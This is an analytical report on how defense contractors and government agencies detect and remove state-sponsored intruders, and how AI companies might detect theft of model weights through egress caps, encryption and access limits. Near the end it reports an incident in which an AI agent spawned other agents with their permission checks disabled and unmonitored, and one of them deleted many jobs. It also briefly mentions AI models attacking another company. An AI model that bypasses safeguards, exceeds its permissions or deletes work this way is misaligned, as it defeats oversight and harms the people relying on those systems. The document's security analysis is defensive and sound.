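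Nothing in the company's chronology suggests an outside tip. The company relied on antivirus software to recognize the odd behavior. After the attack, it planned to put behavior detection on every computer, so some may not have had it before. If the intruders had reached only those computers, they might have stayed unnoticed for longer. In August the company gave details of the flaw, the malware and the intruders' addresses to JPCERT/CC, Japan's center for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, so other organizations may also have benefited from the discovery.

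### MITRE's hidden virtual machines

MITRE is a nonprofit that does research for the US government and maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of intruders' techniques. In April 2024, MITRE disclosed that a foreign state had broken into NERVE, an unclassified network for research and prototyping (MITRE, 2024). MITRE later attributed the attack to China.

*Technical Deep Dive* (Crumpton, 2024) dates the first evidence of the MITRE intrusion to December 31, 2023. The intruders got in by exploiting two flaws in an Ivanti remote-access gateway, ten days before Ivanti disclosed the flaws. By January 7 they had reached MITRE's VMware system, which runs many virtual machines on shared hardware, and installed the BRICKSTORM backdoor there. They copied data out on January 19. From mid-February to mid-March they tried and failed to move into MITRE's corporate network.

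MITRE didn't detect the intrusion until April, according to Dark Reading's *MITRE ATT&CKED* (2024). The dwell time was therefore at least 92 days, and could have been as long as 110 if MITRE detected the intrusion on the day of the announcement. The known transfer on January 19 was at least ten weeks before detection.

MITRE counts as a self-detected case only because of one phrase in its statement, "after detecting suspicious activity". The statement didn't describe the activity, and MITRE gave Dark Reading no further details of the timeline.

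MITRE also had general warnings from outside. The flaws became public on January 10, and CISA and Mandiant published advisories two days later. MITRE upgraded, replaced and hardened its gateway as the government and Ivanti advised, but by then the intruders had another way in. Mandiant had also published indicators for a Chinese espionage group it calls UNC5221, and these overlapped with what MITRE found. MITRE may have discovered the intrusion by searching for those indicators, though it hasn't said so.

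The intruders had created some virtual machines that didn't appear in VMware's normal inventory, so an administrator who looked only at the usual management screen would have seen nothing wrong. Crumpton and Clancy (2024) explain in *Infiltrating Defenses* that defenders can find such machines by comparing the official inventory with a list of what is actually running. MITRE and the security company CrowdStrike published scripts that do this.

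### BRICKSTORM and the equipment nobody watches

BRICKSTORM has often gone unnoticed for much longer than at MITRE. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes Mandiant's investigations of it since March 2025, which produced the average dwell time of 393 days, about four times as long as MITRE took to find its intruders. The victims in Mandiant's investigations were mostly law firms, technology companies and providers of business services, so the average does not describe defense contractors specifically, though contractors use the same kinds of equipment.

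If intruders go unnoticed for the average of 393 days, a firm that keeps logs for 90 days, as is common, has no record of the first 303. Mandiant's investigators therefore often could not determine how the intruders had entered.

The backdoor runs on firewalls, remote-access gateways and the servers that manage virtual machines. Companies often leave such equipment out of their inventories and central logs, and it usually can't run security software. It also has little storage, according to Google Cloud, so investigators may find few traces on it. Some espionage groups have used a device's built-in tools to read passwords from the traffic passing through it. This let them collect passwords without accessing employees' computers, where security software might have detected the theft.

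The BRICKSTORM intruders used administrators' real passwords to move from this equipment to other systems. In some cases they logged in to a company's internal code store through its ordinary web page and downloaded the contents, as a software developer might. In at least two cases they copied virtual machines that held login data and never switched the copies on, so the security software inside them never ran and could not raise an alarm. The management server recorded the copying, but someone had to read that record and know that no administrator had ordered it.

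In several cases the intruders had deleted BRICKSTORM before investigators arrived, and only old backups showed that it had been there. Mandiant advises companies to set an alert for logs that stop unexpectedly, since the gap may be the only visible sign of an intrusion.

Indicators of compromise are little help against this group. Yoder and colleagues saw no reuse of malware samples or command-server addresses between victims, so they recommend looking for unusual behavior instead. A firewall's management address, for example, should contact the internet only to fetch updates or send crash reports to the manufacturer. If it makes a lasting connection to any other address, the device needs a forensic examination.

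Several companies found BRICKSTORM by scanning their backups with detection rules, which match patterns in a program's code and so can recognize a new sample. The companies ran the scans and detected the intruder themselves, but outside researchers had probably written the rules. Most of what a firm calls its own monitoring depends on outside knowledge in this way. That knowledge also has to apply to the particular intruder, which is partly why RUAG and the Swiss government could disagree about whether the company had neglected the indicators it received.

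### Too many alarms for the analysts

Lockheed caught an intruder with valid credentials because the behavior didn't match the user's job. Every large company has many honest employees whose behavior changes too, for example when they join a new project. If N is the number of accounts, f is the chance that a detection rule wrongly flags an honest account on a given day, and d is the chance that it flags the one account an intruder is using, then

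share of alarms that are genuine ≈ d / (d + f × N)

Lockheed had about 123,000 employees in 2013. If each had one account, and a detection rule wrongly flagged one account in a thousand each day, analysts would get about 123 false alarms a day. Even if the rule also flagged the intruder every day, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. At half an hour per alarm, checking them would take about eight full-time analysts, and a large company has many such rules.

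The company could make the rule less sensitive. At one false alarm per 100,000 accounts, the analysts would get about one a day, but an intruder who copied a few files at a time might no longer trigger the rule. Mandiant recommends treating even routine malware alerts as high priority, because in criminal cases a second group may take over the first group's access within seconds. This makes sense, but it adds work for a team that may already be ignoring alerts for lack of time.

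A firm with 50 employees would get a false alarm from the same rule only once every 20 days, but it may have nobody with the time or training to set up the rule. The Australian subcontractor, for instance, had only one IT person.

### What the NSA's signatures added

In 2011, the Pentagon tested whether secret intelligence could make up for some of these weaknesses. It gave NSA "signatures", patterns that identify known malicious activity, to the internet carriers that served 17 defense contractors. The carriers quarantined incoming emails that matched a signature and redirected traffic bound for malicious sites.

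Carnegie Mellon University evaluated the pilot for the Pentagon. ExecutiveGov, citing The Washington Post, reported that the pilot detected 52 cases of malicious activity, only two of which came from NSA data that the companies did not already have. That is about 4 percent, but with so few cases, the long-run share could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 percent to about 13 percent.

The participants included Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Northrop Grumman, which had some of the best security teams in the industry. The government's signatures seem to have added little for companies like these. By October 2012, five of the 17 had left the successor program to put their resources into other priorities, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s cyber pilot dropout rate signals trouble ahead* (2012). Nextgov suggested that taking part had been too burdensome, so the data's limited usefulness may not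 have been the only reason they left.

Officials had a more favorable view of the pilot. In August 2011, Deputy Defense Secretary William Lynn credited it with stopping hundreds of attempted intrusions and revealing hundreds of new signatures, according to Miles's *Sharing intelligence helps contractors strengthen cyber defenses*. The hundreds of intrusions may not contradict the 52 cases, since one case could involve many emails and neither account defines what it counted. After the evaluation, Eric Rosenbach, the Pentagon's chief cyber official, called the pilot largely successful. He said in Reuters' *Decision on expanding cyber defense program due in March* (2012) that it wasn't perfect but provided "some additional measure of protection", and that the government would use the study's lessons to improve it.

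Rosenbach's argument has some merit, since even one extra detection could protect an important weapon design. The 4 percent figure may also understate what the companies had learned from the government. Teresa Takai, then the Pentagon's chief information officer, told the House Armed Services Committee about a program that shared classified threat information with contractors. Some of the data they "already had" may have come from that program. The pilot measured what NSA signatures added for well-informed companies, which is less than the value of all government intelligence.

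The Carnegie Mellon study also found that government monitoring could help companies with weaker defenses. The NSA now offers contractors a filtering service that stops their computers from reaching known malicious web addresses. According to NSA's *Cybersecurity Services* (2024), the service had made 4 billion blocks, and more than 140 million of them, or about 3.5 percent, came from indicators that the NSA had provided. That is close to the share in the pilot, although the two figures measure different things, because one infected computer can trigger thousands of blocks. But a small firm without its own filter benefits from all 4 billion, including the blocks based on data that a company like Lockheed could get elsewhere.

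### Large contractors and small suppliers

Large contractors can afford monitoring that small suppliers cannot. Lockheed's network covered 570 sites in 60 countries, and Adegbite described its monitoring system as a multimillion-dollar investment that made sense only for companies likely to attract APTs. In Infosecurity Magazine's *1000 DoD Contractors Now Covered by NSA’s Free Cyber Services Program*, the NSA's Bailey Bickley describes many defense firms as "under-resourced and overwhelmed" by the attacks on their networks. One contractor that uses the NSA's filtering service called it "one less expense, and one less worry", according to the agency.

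Nobody seems to have published a study that compares dwell times or internal discovery rates at large and small contractors. Small suppliers very likely detect fewer state intruders themselves than large ones do, but how many fewer is unknown.

Large organizations can also be slow to detect intruders. Mitsubishi Electric, which managed about 245,000 machines, took more than three months, and so did MITRE, whose staff write the reference work on intruders' behavior. An older Pentagon study, described in PubKGroup's *Small contractors struggle to meet cybersecurity standards, Pentagon finds*, found that small contractors were struggling with the department's security rules and that larger ones weren't doing as well as they thought. It also found that big companies tended to give their subcontractors a lot of data they didn't need. A prime contractor with excellent monitoring can therefore lose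 a design through a supplier that has none. Sending the supplier fewer files would be much cheaper than building it a security team.

### Why early catches stay private

A contractor that removes an intruder on the first day, before any data has left, has little reason to tell the public. Lockheed's case became known partly because the response was disruptive. eWeek reported that the company shut down remote access and reset every user's password. A technology blogger then reported trouble at a "very large U.S. defense contractor" before Lockheed had commented publicly, according to SecurityWeek. Lockheed issued its statement after a Reuters story had spread widely, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Lockheed Martin Cyber Attack*.

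According to *Mitsubishi data breach*, Mitsubishi Electric announced a break-in 206 days after the first alarm, shortly after two Japanese newspapers had reported it. The company later apologized for the delay. It noticed another incident on November 16, 2020, through unusual access to a cloud service, and disclosed it within four days in its *不正アクセスによる情報流出について* (2020). That incident had exposed suppliers' bank details, and the company might not have announced it otherwise.

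Contractors sometimes disclose intrusions they caught relatively quickly. Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *Notice Concerning Unauthorized Access to Nagoya Area Network* describes an infection on April 29, 2020, when an employee working from home downloaded a malicious file. The company detected the unauthorized access 22 days later, on May 21, three days after the malware began to spread on the internal network. However, the intruder may not have worked for a state.

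The public record can understate how often contractors detect intrusions themselves if most early catches go unpublicized. Suppose that contractors find 60 of 100 intrusions within days and outsiders find the other 40. If 5 percent of the contractors' cases and half of the outsiders' cases become public, the record will contain three cases of self-detection and 20 of external notification. Contractors would appear to find 13 percent of intrusions themselves, when the true share is 60 percent. These percentages are invented, but a much smaller difference in publicity would still make contractors' monitoring look worse than it is.

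Companies also have some reason to exaggerate their role in detection, since finding an intrusion themselves sounds better than hearing about it from the FBI. A company can leave out the tip that made its analysts look, which would make self-detection seem more common among published cases than it is. This probably matters less than the early catches missing from the public record, because the agency that gave the tip could contradict a false account, while people don't ask about an intrusion they haven't heard of.

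Mandiant's data, in which victims found 52 percent of intrusions themselves, avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on press coverage. But a contractor that catches an intruder on the first day and handles the break-in alone may never hire Mandiant. The Pentagon probably has better information, because contractors must file incident reports no matter who found the intruder. If DC3 published how many of those reports followed an alert from the contractor's own monitoring, without naming the firms, outsiders could estimate how often contractors catch intruders themselves.

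## The time between the first warning and the intruder's removal

Dwell time ends when the victim discovers the intrusion, but the intruder may go on copying files long after that. The first known sign of the hackers at the arms maker QinetiQ North America dates from late 2007, and naval investigators first warned the company that December, so the dwell time was a few months at most. The thefts continued for nearly three years after the warning, and in September 2010 the FBI called to tell the company that it was losing data again.

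A company that receives a warning has to confirm that it is real and find out which computers and accounts the intruder controls. It then decides whether to watch the intruder or act at once. After removing the intruder, it has to check that nobody has come back. *Responding to Intrusions*, a guide from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, puts collecting evidence first, then containing the intruder, then closing every way in. The order matters because reinstalling an infected computer removes the malware but also destroys the evidence of how it got there.

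Any of these steps can take a long time. RUAG took about six weeks to confirm the lead, and specialists then watched the intruders for months. Mitsubishi Electric was much quicker and blocked the intruders' known addresses within 19 days of its first alarm.

### The warnings to QinetiQ

QinetiQ North America, the American subsidiary of a British defense company, worked on drones, robots and satellites. Riley and Elgin (2013) reconstructed the hacking of QinetiQ North America from internal reports, leaked emails and interviews in *China Cyberspies Outwit U.S. Stealing Military Secrets*, a Bloomberg investigation.

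The first warning came from an agent of the Naval Criminal Investigative Service, which had found the stolen data while investigating something else. The agent told QinetiQ's small security team that two people at its headquarters in McLean, Virginia, were losing confidential data from their laptops. The agent did not say who the hackers were, although American intelligence had tracked them since at least 2002. The agent also left out the classified fact that they were attacking other defense contractors.

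QinetiQ hired a forensics expert, Brian Dykstra, and gave him four days to investigate. Dykstra said the company did not give him the time or the data to check whether the hackers had reached other employees. He warned in his report that QinetiQ was probably not seeing the full extent of the intrusion. Within weeks, NASA told the company that hackers had used one of its computers to try to break into the space agency. QinetiQ treated this and the attacks in the following months as isolated incidents.

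| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2007 | Naval investigators warn QinetiQ about two employees' laptops |
| January 7, 2008 | NASA reports an attempted break-in from a QinetiQ computer |
| February 2008 | Hackers breach the Technology Solutions Group, which makes drones and robots |
| 2009 | Hackers spend 251 days raiding at least 151 of the group's machines and take 20 GB |
| March 2010 | Hackers log in with a network administrator's stolen password and search at least 14 servers in four days |
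| April 2010 | QinetiQ hires two security companies, Terremark and HBGary |
| Mid-June 2010 | The investigators believe the network is clean |
| Early September 2010 | The FBI reports that QinetiQ is losing data again |

The naval agent's silence about the other victims may have made the problem look smaller than it was. But NASA's warning showed that the hackers controlled a QinetiQ computer well enough to attack someone else from it, and the company still didn't change its approach. Cost seems to have mattered more. William Ribich, who ran the Technology Solutions Group until November 2009, told Bloomberg that a company could spend all its resources chasing such things. He had to weigh an uncertain risk against a growing list of security products and consulting fees. Any manager would find that hard, but the risk was uncertain partly because QinetiQ had allowed only four days to investigate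 it.

The hackers sent out the 20 GB in small packets to avoid attention, averaging about 80 MB a day. The Register's *'Chinese' attack sucks secrets from US defence contractor* and Dark Reading both put QinetiQ's loss at terabytes, but Riley and Elgin gave that figure for the whole campaign against American defense contractors. QinetiQ's total is unknown, since the 20 GB covers one division in one year.

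QinetiQ employees working remotely could log in with only a password. Some months before the hackers used the administrator's password, Mandiant had recommended also requiring a code that changes. QinetiQ ignored the advice, according to a person familiar with Mandiant's report.

### The cleanup that failed

In spring 2010, HBGary installed software on more than 1,900 QinetiQ computers to search for malicious code. The software wouldn't load on at least a third of them, and it missed some infections on the rest. Matthew Anglin, who coordinated the work for QinetiQ, complained that the consultants wasted time on harmless programs. HBGary accused Terremark of withholding information. Terremark thought the hackers knew HBGary was hunting them and were using its technology to delete their traces.

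A search with gaps like these is unlikely to find everything. If it finds each infected computer with probability p, and k computers are infected, then

P(finding all of them) = p^k

If p, the chance that the software finds any one infected computer, is two-thirds, the chance of finding all of ten infected computers is under 2 percent. Even if p is 95 percent, the chance is about 60 percent for ten computers and 8 percent for 50. These numbers are a rough guide because the formula assumes that the software's failures are independent, and real investigators also use logs and network traffic. An intruder can sometimes use one missed computer to get back into the others.

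After the FBI's call in September, the investigators returned and found malware within hours. Some of it had been there since 2009 and had survived the June cleanup, so the hackers had probably never lost their access. During this second search, employees began deleting HBGary's software because it slowed their computers, and QinetiQ's IT staff approved. That fall, Terremark concluded that the Comment Crew, or APT1, had targeted the company since 2007 and had operated in its network continuously since at least 2009.

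Much of this account rests on emails and reports that the hacker group Anonymous stole from HBGary and published in 2011. Former HBGary executives and Christopher Day, who had been a senior manager at Terremark, confirmed that the documents were authentic. The documents are unusually frank, but many of them reflect the view of a small security company that was quarreling with another consultant and losing patience with its client. The counts of machines and gigabytes come from an internal damage assessment and deserve more weight than HBGary employees' jokes about QinetiQ's competence. The leaked record stops around the end of 2010, so it doesn't show when, or whether, QinetiQ removed the hackers.

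QinetiQ declined to comment to Bloomberg, citing a general policy of not discussing security measures. Riley Mixson, a member of the board that oversaw its American business, said that "everything was duly reported" and hung up. The company also did not respond to the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, which argued in *Company Hit By Chinese Hackers Still a Trusted Fed Supplier* that QinetiQ deserved some sanction. Several federal agencies had investigated the lapses, but by May 2013 the State Department, which could have stopped QinetiQ from handling restricted military technology, had taken no action. In May 2012 the Transportation Department gave the company a $4.7 million cybersecurity contract.

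### Whether to watch the intruder or act at once

A company can disconnect an infected computer the day it finds the infection, but the intruder will probably notice and switch to another way in, as Russian groups did when contractors reset only the passwords they knew the hackers had stolen. If the company watches the intruder first, it can find the other computers, accounts and command servers the intruder is using, then cut them all off at the same time. It may also learn what the intruder is looking for.

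Watching an intruder only works if the company can see most of what the intruder does. RUAG's investigators had to install a wiretap for this. The staff involved have to keep their plans out of any email system the intruder can read, and someone has to be ready to cut the intruder off at short notice. The investigation also has to stay secret from the public, and RUAG's investigators lost that secrecy when the press reported the case.

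Watching an intruder instead of removing them lets the theft continue. Immediate removal makes most sense when the company already understands the intrusion well, or when the intruder can reach data too valuable to risk. The company still needs a way to detect the intruder's return, because it will probably have missed something.

The best-documented example comes from a government agency, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the files from background checks for security clearances. SecurityWeek reported that in March 2014 the government's cyber response team told OPM that a third party had seen hackers copying data out of OPM's network. OPM watched the intruder until late May. According to Krebs on Security (2016), the intruder then got dangerously close to the background-check data, and on May 27 OPM carried out a coordinated removal it called the "Big Bang". OPM reset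 administrators' accounts, created new accounts for affected users and took compromised systems offline.

According to CBS News, an official named Wagner said that "the risk of kicking them out too early had come and gone" and that the danger by then was leaving the intruder in too long.

But OPM had missed a second intruder, who had logged in on May 7, 2014, with a contractor's credentials and installed a backdoor. This intruder kept access when OPM removed the first, stole background-check files, personnel records and fingerprints, and remained undetected until April 2015. *The OPM Data Breach* (2016) presents the House Oversight Committee's year-long investigation into these losses. According to Dark Reading, the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, argued that OPM could have prevented the later theft by securing its data in March 2014 and then "pulling the plug" on the first intruder.

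Chaffetz is probably right about securing the data. Removing the first intruder in March would not necessarily have kept out someone who arrived in May with valid credentials. If the two were working together, as he believed, removing the first one earlier might have brought the second in sooner. The case shows that defenders can watch one intruder closely for about two months and still miss another.

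A simple calculation helps to show how long watching can be worthwhile. Suppose that a company which acts at once has a probability q₀ of missing a way back in, and that watching for T days first reduces this to q₁. If the company misses something, the theft continues for D more days until the next discovery. The expected number of further days of theft is q₀ × D if the company acts at once and T + q₁ × D if it watches first. Watching is better when

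T < (q₀ − q₁) × D

At QinetiQ, about 80 days passed between the June cleanup and the FBI's call. Suppose, for illustration, that watching the intruders before removing them would have cut the chance of missing something from 60 to 20 percent. Watching would then have been worthwhile for up to 32 days, which is 40 percent of 80. But the consultants' tools may have been too poor for any amount of watching to help much.

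The calculation also assumes that every day of theft does the same damage. If most of a company's value is in a few files, an intruder can take them in an afternoon, and an average daily loss is of little use. The company has to find out quickly whether the intruder has already copied those files. If not, it can move them out of reach and watch what the intruder does elsewhere, although the intruder may notice that they are missing. OPM waited until its intruder was close to the most sensitive records, which left little room for error.

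### Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and the ministry that read the news

A company can know about an intruder for weeks without the government that depends on it knowing. In 2011, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries was Japan's largest weapons maker, building warships, missiles and fighter jets. CIO Insight's *Japanese Defense Contractor Hit by Cyber-Attack* (2011) dates an attack on the company to August 11 and reports at least eight kinds of malware on about 45 servers and 38 computers. International Business Times' *Japan tells arms supplier to probe cyber attack* reports that a company spokesman confirmed the total of 83 machines, at 11 locations.

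Mitsubishi Heavy found the breach in August, but the defense ministry learned of it only from press reports on Monday, September 19, according to a Reuters story carried by TimesLIVE, *Japan weapons hack was kept quiet* (2011). The press accounts do not include the day of discovery. The company knew at least 19 days before the ministry did, and as many as 39 if it noticed the attack on the first day. According to eWeek, it had reported the incident to the police and expected to finish its own investigation by the end of September.

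The ministry required contractors to tell it promptly about any breach of sensitive or classified information. When the news came out, Mitsubishi Heavy said some network information, such as IP addresses, might have leaked. If the company believed nothing more serious had leaked, it may have thought it did not have to report the breach yet. A ministry spokesman said the ministry, not the company, should decide whether the information was important.

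He had a good argument, because Mitsubishi Heavy couldn't know what it had lost until it finished investigating. The company later acknowledged a possible leak of sensitive data, according to eWEEK's *Mitsubishi Heavy Admits 'Possibility' Cyber-Attackers Stole Sensitive Data*. Sources told the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that the hackers had taken information about fighter jets and nuclear power plants, which the company declined to confirm. When a company's duty to report depends on what the intruder took, it has a reason to wait just when the military would most want to hear from it.

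### The 72-hour rule

The American rule is contract clause DFARS 252.204-7012. Its current text, *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), counts even a "potentially adverse effect" on a system or its data as a cyber incident, so the rule can apply without a confirmed loss. The clause covers unclassified systems that hold protected defense information. It also covers incidents that affect a contractor's ability to provide transport or other support that its contract identifies as operationally critical, whether or not the intruder touched any military data.

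A contractor that discovers such an incident must report it to the Pentagon within 72 hours. It must look for compromised computers, accounts and data, including on other parts of its network that the intruder may have reached, and send any malware it isolates to DC3. It must also keep images (complete copies) of all the systems it knows were affected, along with relevant recordings of network traffic, for at least 90 days after the report, so the Pentagon can examine the evidence even if the contractor has wiped the machines. Subcontractors report directly to the Pentagon and give the report number to the company that hired them.

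Which computers a contractor has to keep disk images of depends on how thoroughly it has searched for the intruder. After a four-day inquiry like QinetiQ's in 2007, a company might save copies of only two laptops.

The 72 hours start at discovery, which the clause doesn't define. According to DC3 officials in GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022), some companies start counting after an internal review confirms the incident, which delays the report by several weeks. Such a company could get a call from the FBI on March 1, confirm the break-in on March 22, report it on March 25, and consider itself on time. During the SolarWinds campaign, in which Russian intelligence hid malware in a widely used program, several contractors found the malware on their systems and didn't report it because they hadn't seen it run or take any data.

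Contractors filed more than 1,500 mandatory reports from 2015 to 2021. GAO estimated that 51 percent arrived more than four days after discovery and 20 percent more than 20 days after. These delays are much shorter than the four to seven months that one transport contractor in the Senate inquiry took to report. But if companies supplied the discovery dates themselves, some real delays were longer than recorded.

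Prompt reports also tend to be incomplete. In an estimated 55 percent, the company did not know whether the attack had succeeded, and only 11 percent of reports had a follow-up. DC3 officials told GAO that complete information was generally more important than speed, except when an incident threatened a contractor's ability to support the military. They could not enforce the deadline themselves, because enforcement is up to the official in charge of each contract.

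GAO recommended that the Pentagon find ways to get fuller and faster reports. In 2023, the Pentagon began briefing contractors on reporting. It also offered them free security services, though neither measure defines what counts as discovery. GAO later cited both measures as its reasons for marking the recommendation as implemented.

The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo that rewrites the surrounding regulations, keeps the 72-hour reporting deadline. It also tells contracting officers not to treat a report, by itself, as evidence of poor security. This is useful because a company that expects punishment has a reason to delay acknowledging that it has found a breach. The memo also suspends a plan to require outside security assessments for more contractors from November 2026, so the Pentagon will continue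 to rely heavily on companies' self-assessments.

In June 2026, the government proposed extending the 72-hour reporting duty to civilian agencies' contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. An earlier version, from January 2025, would have given them eight hours to report and covered "suspected" incidents. Mayer Brown's *FAR Council Proposes Revised CUI Safeguarding and Incident-Reporting Framework* (2026) reports that the new proposal drops both, partly to make first reports more accurate. The longer deadline seems sensible, given how little companies know in the first hours. Dropping suspected incidents is riskier, because a company with a credible warning but no proof could spend weeks confirming it before the 72 hours begin.

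## What an AI company could notice while its model weights are being copied

Weapons data keeps changing, so a spy inside a defense contractor has to come back for more. A contractor that discovers the spy after four months can still protect its future documents, so even a warning that comes months late, as at RUAG, can prevent some of the losses.

An AI company gains much less from a late discovery. A finished model's weights are a few very large files, and one complete copy is enough to run the model on suitable computers. The company can't change or disable a stolen copy as it could a stolen password. It can still block the route the hackers used, protect its next model and warn its government that a foreign state may have the stolen one.

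Weights are easier to defend than a missile program's documents in two respects. Half of the documents may be worth about half as much as the full set, but a model with half its weights missing doesn't work. A company can also know exactly where its weights should be. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, notes that a company can isolate weights and keep them on secured servers. A company can't do the same with its techniques and know-how, which are spread across code, documents, messages and researchers' memories.

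Know-how is therefore more like weapons data, and a state would probably want both. Stolen weights also lose value as the field advances. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. A state that wanted to keep up would have to steal newer models or learn to build them.

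A web and news search on December 6, 2026 found no confirmed case of intruders stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a theft could have gone undiscovered. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that American agencies in September accused six Chinese AI firms of extracting abilities from American models through large-scale "distillation", but distillation doesn't require the weights.

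### How long the copying would take

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. Some of the largest open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about this size. Companies don't usually publish the sizes of their closed models, so 1 TB can serve as an estimate for those.

If S is the size of the file and r is the amount the intruder copies per day, copying takes S / r days. Under the constant-risk model,

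P(finishing unnoticed) = exp(−λ × S / r)

where λ is 0.0057 per day for a median dwell time of 122 days.

| Amount copied per day | Time to copy 1 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 1,000 days | 0.3% |
| 10 GB | 100 days | 57% |
| 100 GB | 10 days | 94% |
| 1 TB | 1 day | 99% |

The first row is RUAG's peak rate. At RUAG's average of less than 50 MB a day, copying 1 TB would take more than 50 years. But APT1 took 6.5 TB from one organization in ten months, or about 21 GB a day. At that rate, copying the model would take 47 days, and the chance of finishing unnoticed would be about 77 percent.

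The 0.3 percent in the first row is probably too low, because some intruders are much harder to find than others. If victims never discovered a third of espionage intrusions, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of finishing a 1,000-day copy would be about 34 percent. The thief would have a model almost three years old. If the computing power needed to match a model kept falling as it did from 2012 to 2023, a competitor could by then match this one with about a seventeenth as much. The company might also have deleted the model before the copy was complete.

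The table covers only the days of copying, but an intruder first has to get in and reach the weights. If that takes 90 days and the copying takes ten, the chance of staying unnoticed falls from 94 percent for the copying alone to 57 percent for all 100 days. In this example, most of the company's opportunity to catch the intruder comes before any weights have left.

The model also leaves out the possibility that the transfer itself will raise an alarm. If every 100 GB leaving the network had a 10 percent chance of setting one off, in addition to the ordinary daily risk of detection, the chance of moving 1 TB without an alarm would be 0.9^10, or 35 percent. The chance of finishing a ten-day copy unnoticed would fall from 94 percent to 33 percent. The ordinary daily risk is too low for a company to rely on it against a fast thief, so the company needs alarms that respond to the amount of data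 leaving the network.

Such alarms are harder to set at a company that normally sends out a lot of data. An extra 100 GB a day would be hard to miss at a parts supplier with 50 employees. At an AI company that sends out 10 TB a day, it would add only 1 percent, which may be less than the normal variation from one day to the next.

### Limits on outgoing data

One response is to cap the amount of data leaving the servers that hold the weights. Network equipment measures the outgoing data and slows or blocks anything above the cap. In May 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed "egress bandwidth controls" among the measures it had adopted to protect weights. It expected to have to improve them, writing that its first version would almost certainly not be perfect.

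A cap suits this problem because text is much smaller than a model. A 1,000-word reply takes up about 6 KB, so a company that sends 100 million such replies a day sends about 600 GB. If it set a single cap at twice that amount to allow for busy days, an intruder could use the spare 600 GB a day to copy 1 TB in less than two days.

A separate cap on each server would be much stricter. If 2,000 servers share the work, each normally sends 0.3 GB a day. With the cap again at double the normal amount, an intruder on one server would need about nine years to copy the model. An intruder who controlled all 2,000 servers could still finish in less than two days, so the company has to watch the total as well. It also has to watch where the data goes, since a server that answers customers rarely needs to send anything to an unfamiliar computer abroad.

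The faster the company usually finds intruders, the higher it can set the cap. Under the constant-risk model, it can keep the chance of an unnoticed copy below 1 percent with a cap of about 1.2 GB a day if the median dwell time is 122 days, or almost 11 GB a day if the median is 14 days. Better monitoring would therefore let the company raise the cap, which would then get in its researchers' way less.

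OpenAI described similar measures in a technical report on a July 2026 incident in which its AI models attacked another company. It is restricting outbound connections from its research computers to an approved list of destinations. Even approved connections go through systems that look for intrusions, exfiltration and unusual volumes of data. OpenAI also places some controls in separate layers, so that an intruder who takes over one server can't simply raise that server's limit.

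### Fewer copies and fewer people with access

A cap works best if the weights exist in readable form in only a few places. A company can store them encrypted and decrypt them only on the machines that run the model. A thief who copied the encrypted file would also need the key.

Researchers save many versions of a model during training, and each saved version, or "checkpoint", is another set of weights to protect. OpenAI reported that by July 23 it had locked down the weights of the model family behind the July incident. Six days later it shut down another checkpoint it had since found from the same family. It moved the family's checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. A company that can overlook a checkpoint during an emergency may also fail to notice when somebody copies one.

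The more customers an AI company has, the more machines it needs to serve them, which makes it harder to limit the number of copies of its model weights. According to a security blog's summary of the company's own report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic is concerned about adding computing capacity at several providers whose security is not equally mature.

Limiting who can read the weights makes alerts more useful. If only 50 accounts can read them, a detection rule that would overwhelm the analysts at a company the size of Lockheed Martin produces a false alarm only every few weeks, so the AI company has time to investigate every alert thoroughly.

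Anthropic also requires a second person to approve access to weights. An intruder with one stolen account can't get past this step alone, and an unexpected request gives the second person a reason to ask questions. The blog lists eight controls besides the egress limit and two-person approval, including physical security keys, a list of approved software, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and central monitoring for unusual activity. Anthropic redacted its caveats about six of the ten controls from the public version. This may be sensible, but it means outsiders can't judge how well the controls work.

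In one incident in the same report, an employee gave an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and Anthropic's monitoring covered none of them. One of these agents deleted a large number of other jobs, and people found out only because the jobs had disappeared. A thief who copies weights doesn't have to delete anything, so the company might not get even that clue. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of AI on sensitive machines.

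### Linwei Ding and the value of old records

The case of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, shows how much can depend on log retention. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, describes a Google engineer who "walk[ed] out the front door" with over 500 documents on chip design. Ding took trade secrets about the chips and software Google uses for AI, not model weights.

According to his 2024 federal indictment, Ding uploaded the files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Google noticed another upload in December 2023, and Ding gave its investigator an innocent explanation. Later that month, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a startup at an investor conference in Beijing. It then searched his network activity records and found the earlier uploads. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

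Google's own monitoring produced the first alert, about a year and a half after the first upload. Ding's activities outside the company then gave Google a reason to look further back in its records. If Google had kept those records for only 180 days, they would have begun in the summer of 2023, after the main series of uploads had ended.

Egress limits would have done little against Ding. If 500 documents averaged 1 MB each, they would total half a gigabyte, which would fit within even a cap of 1 GB a day. A 1 TB weights file would be about 2,000 times as large. Ding also had a legitimate reason to open many of Google's files, whereas a foreign intruder has to obtain somebody's account first. His case is therefore better evidence about the theft of know-how than about the theft of weights.

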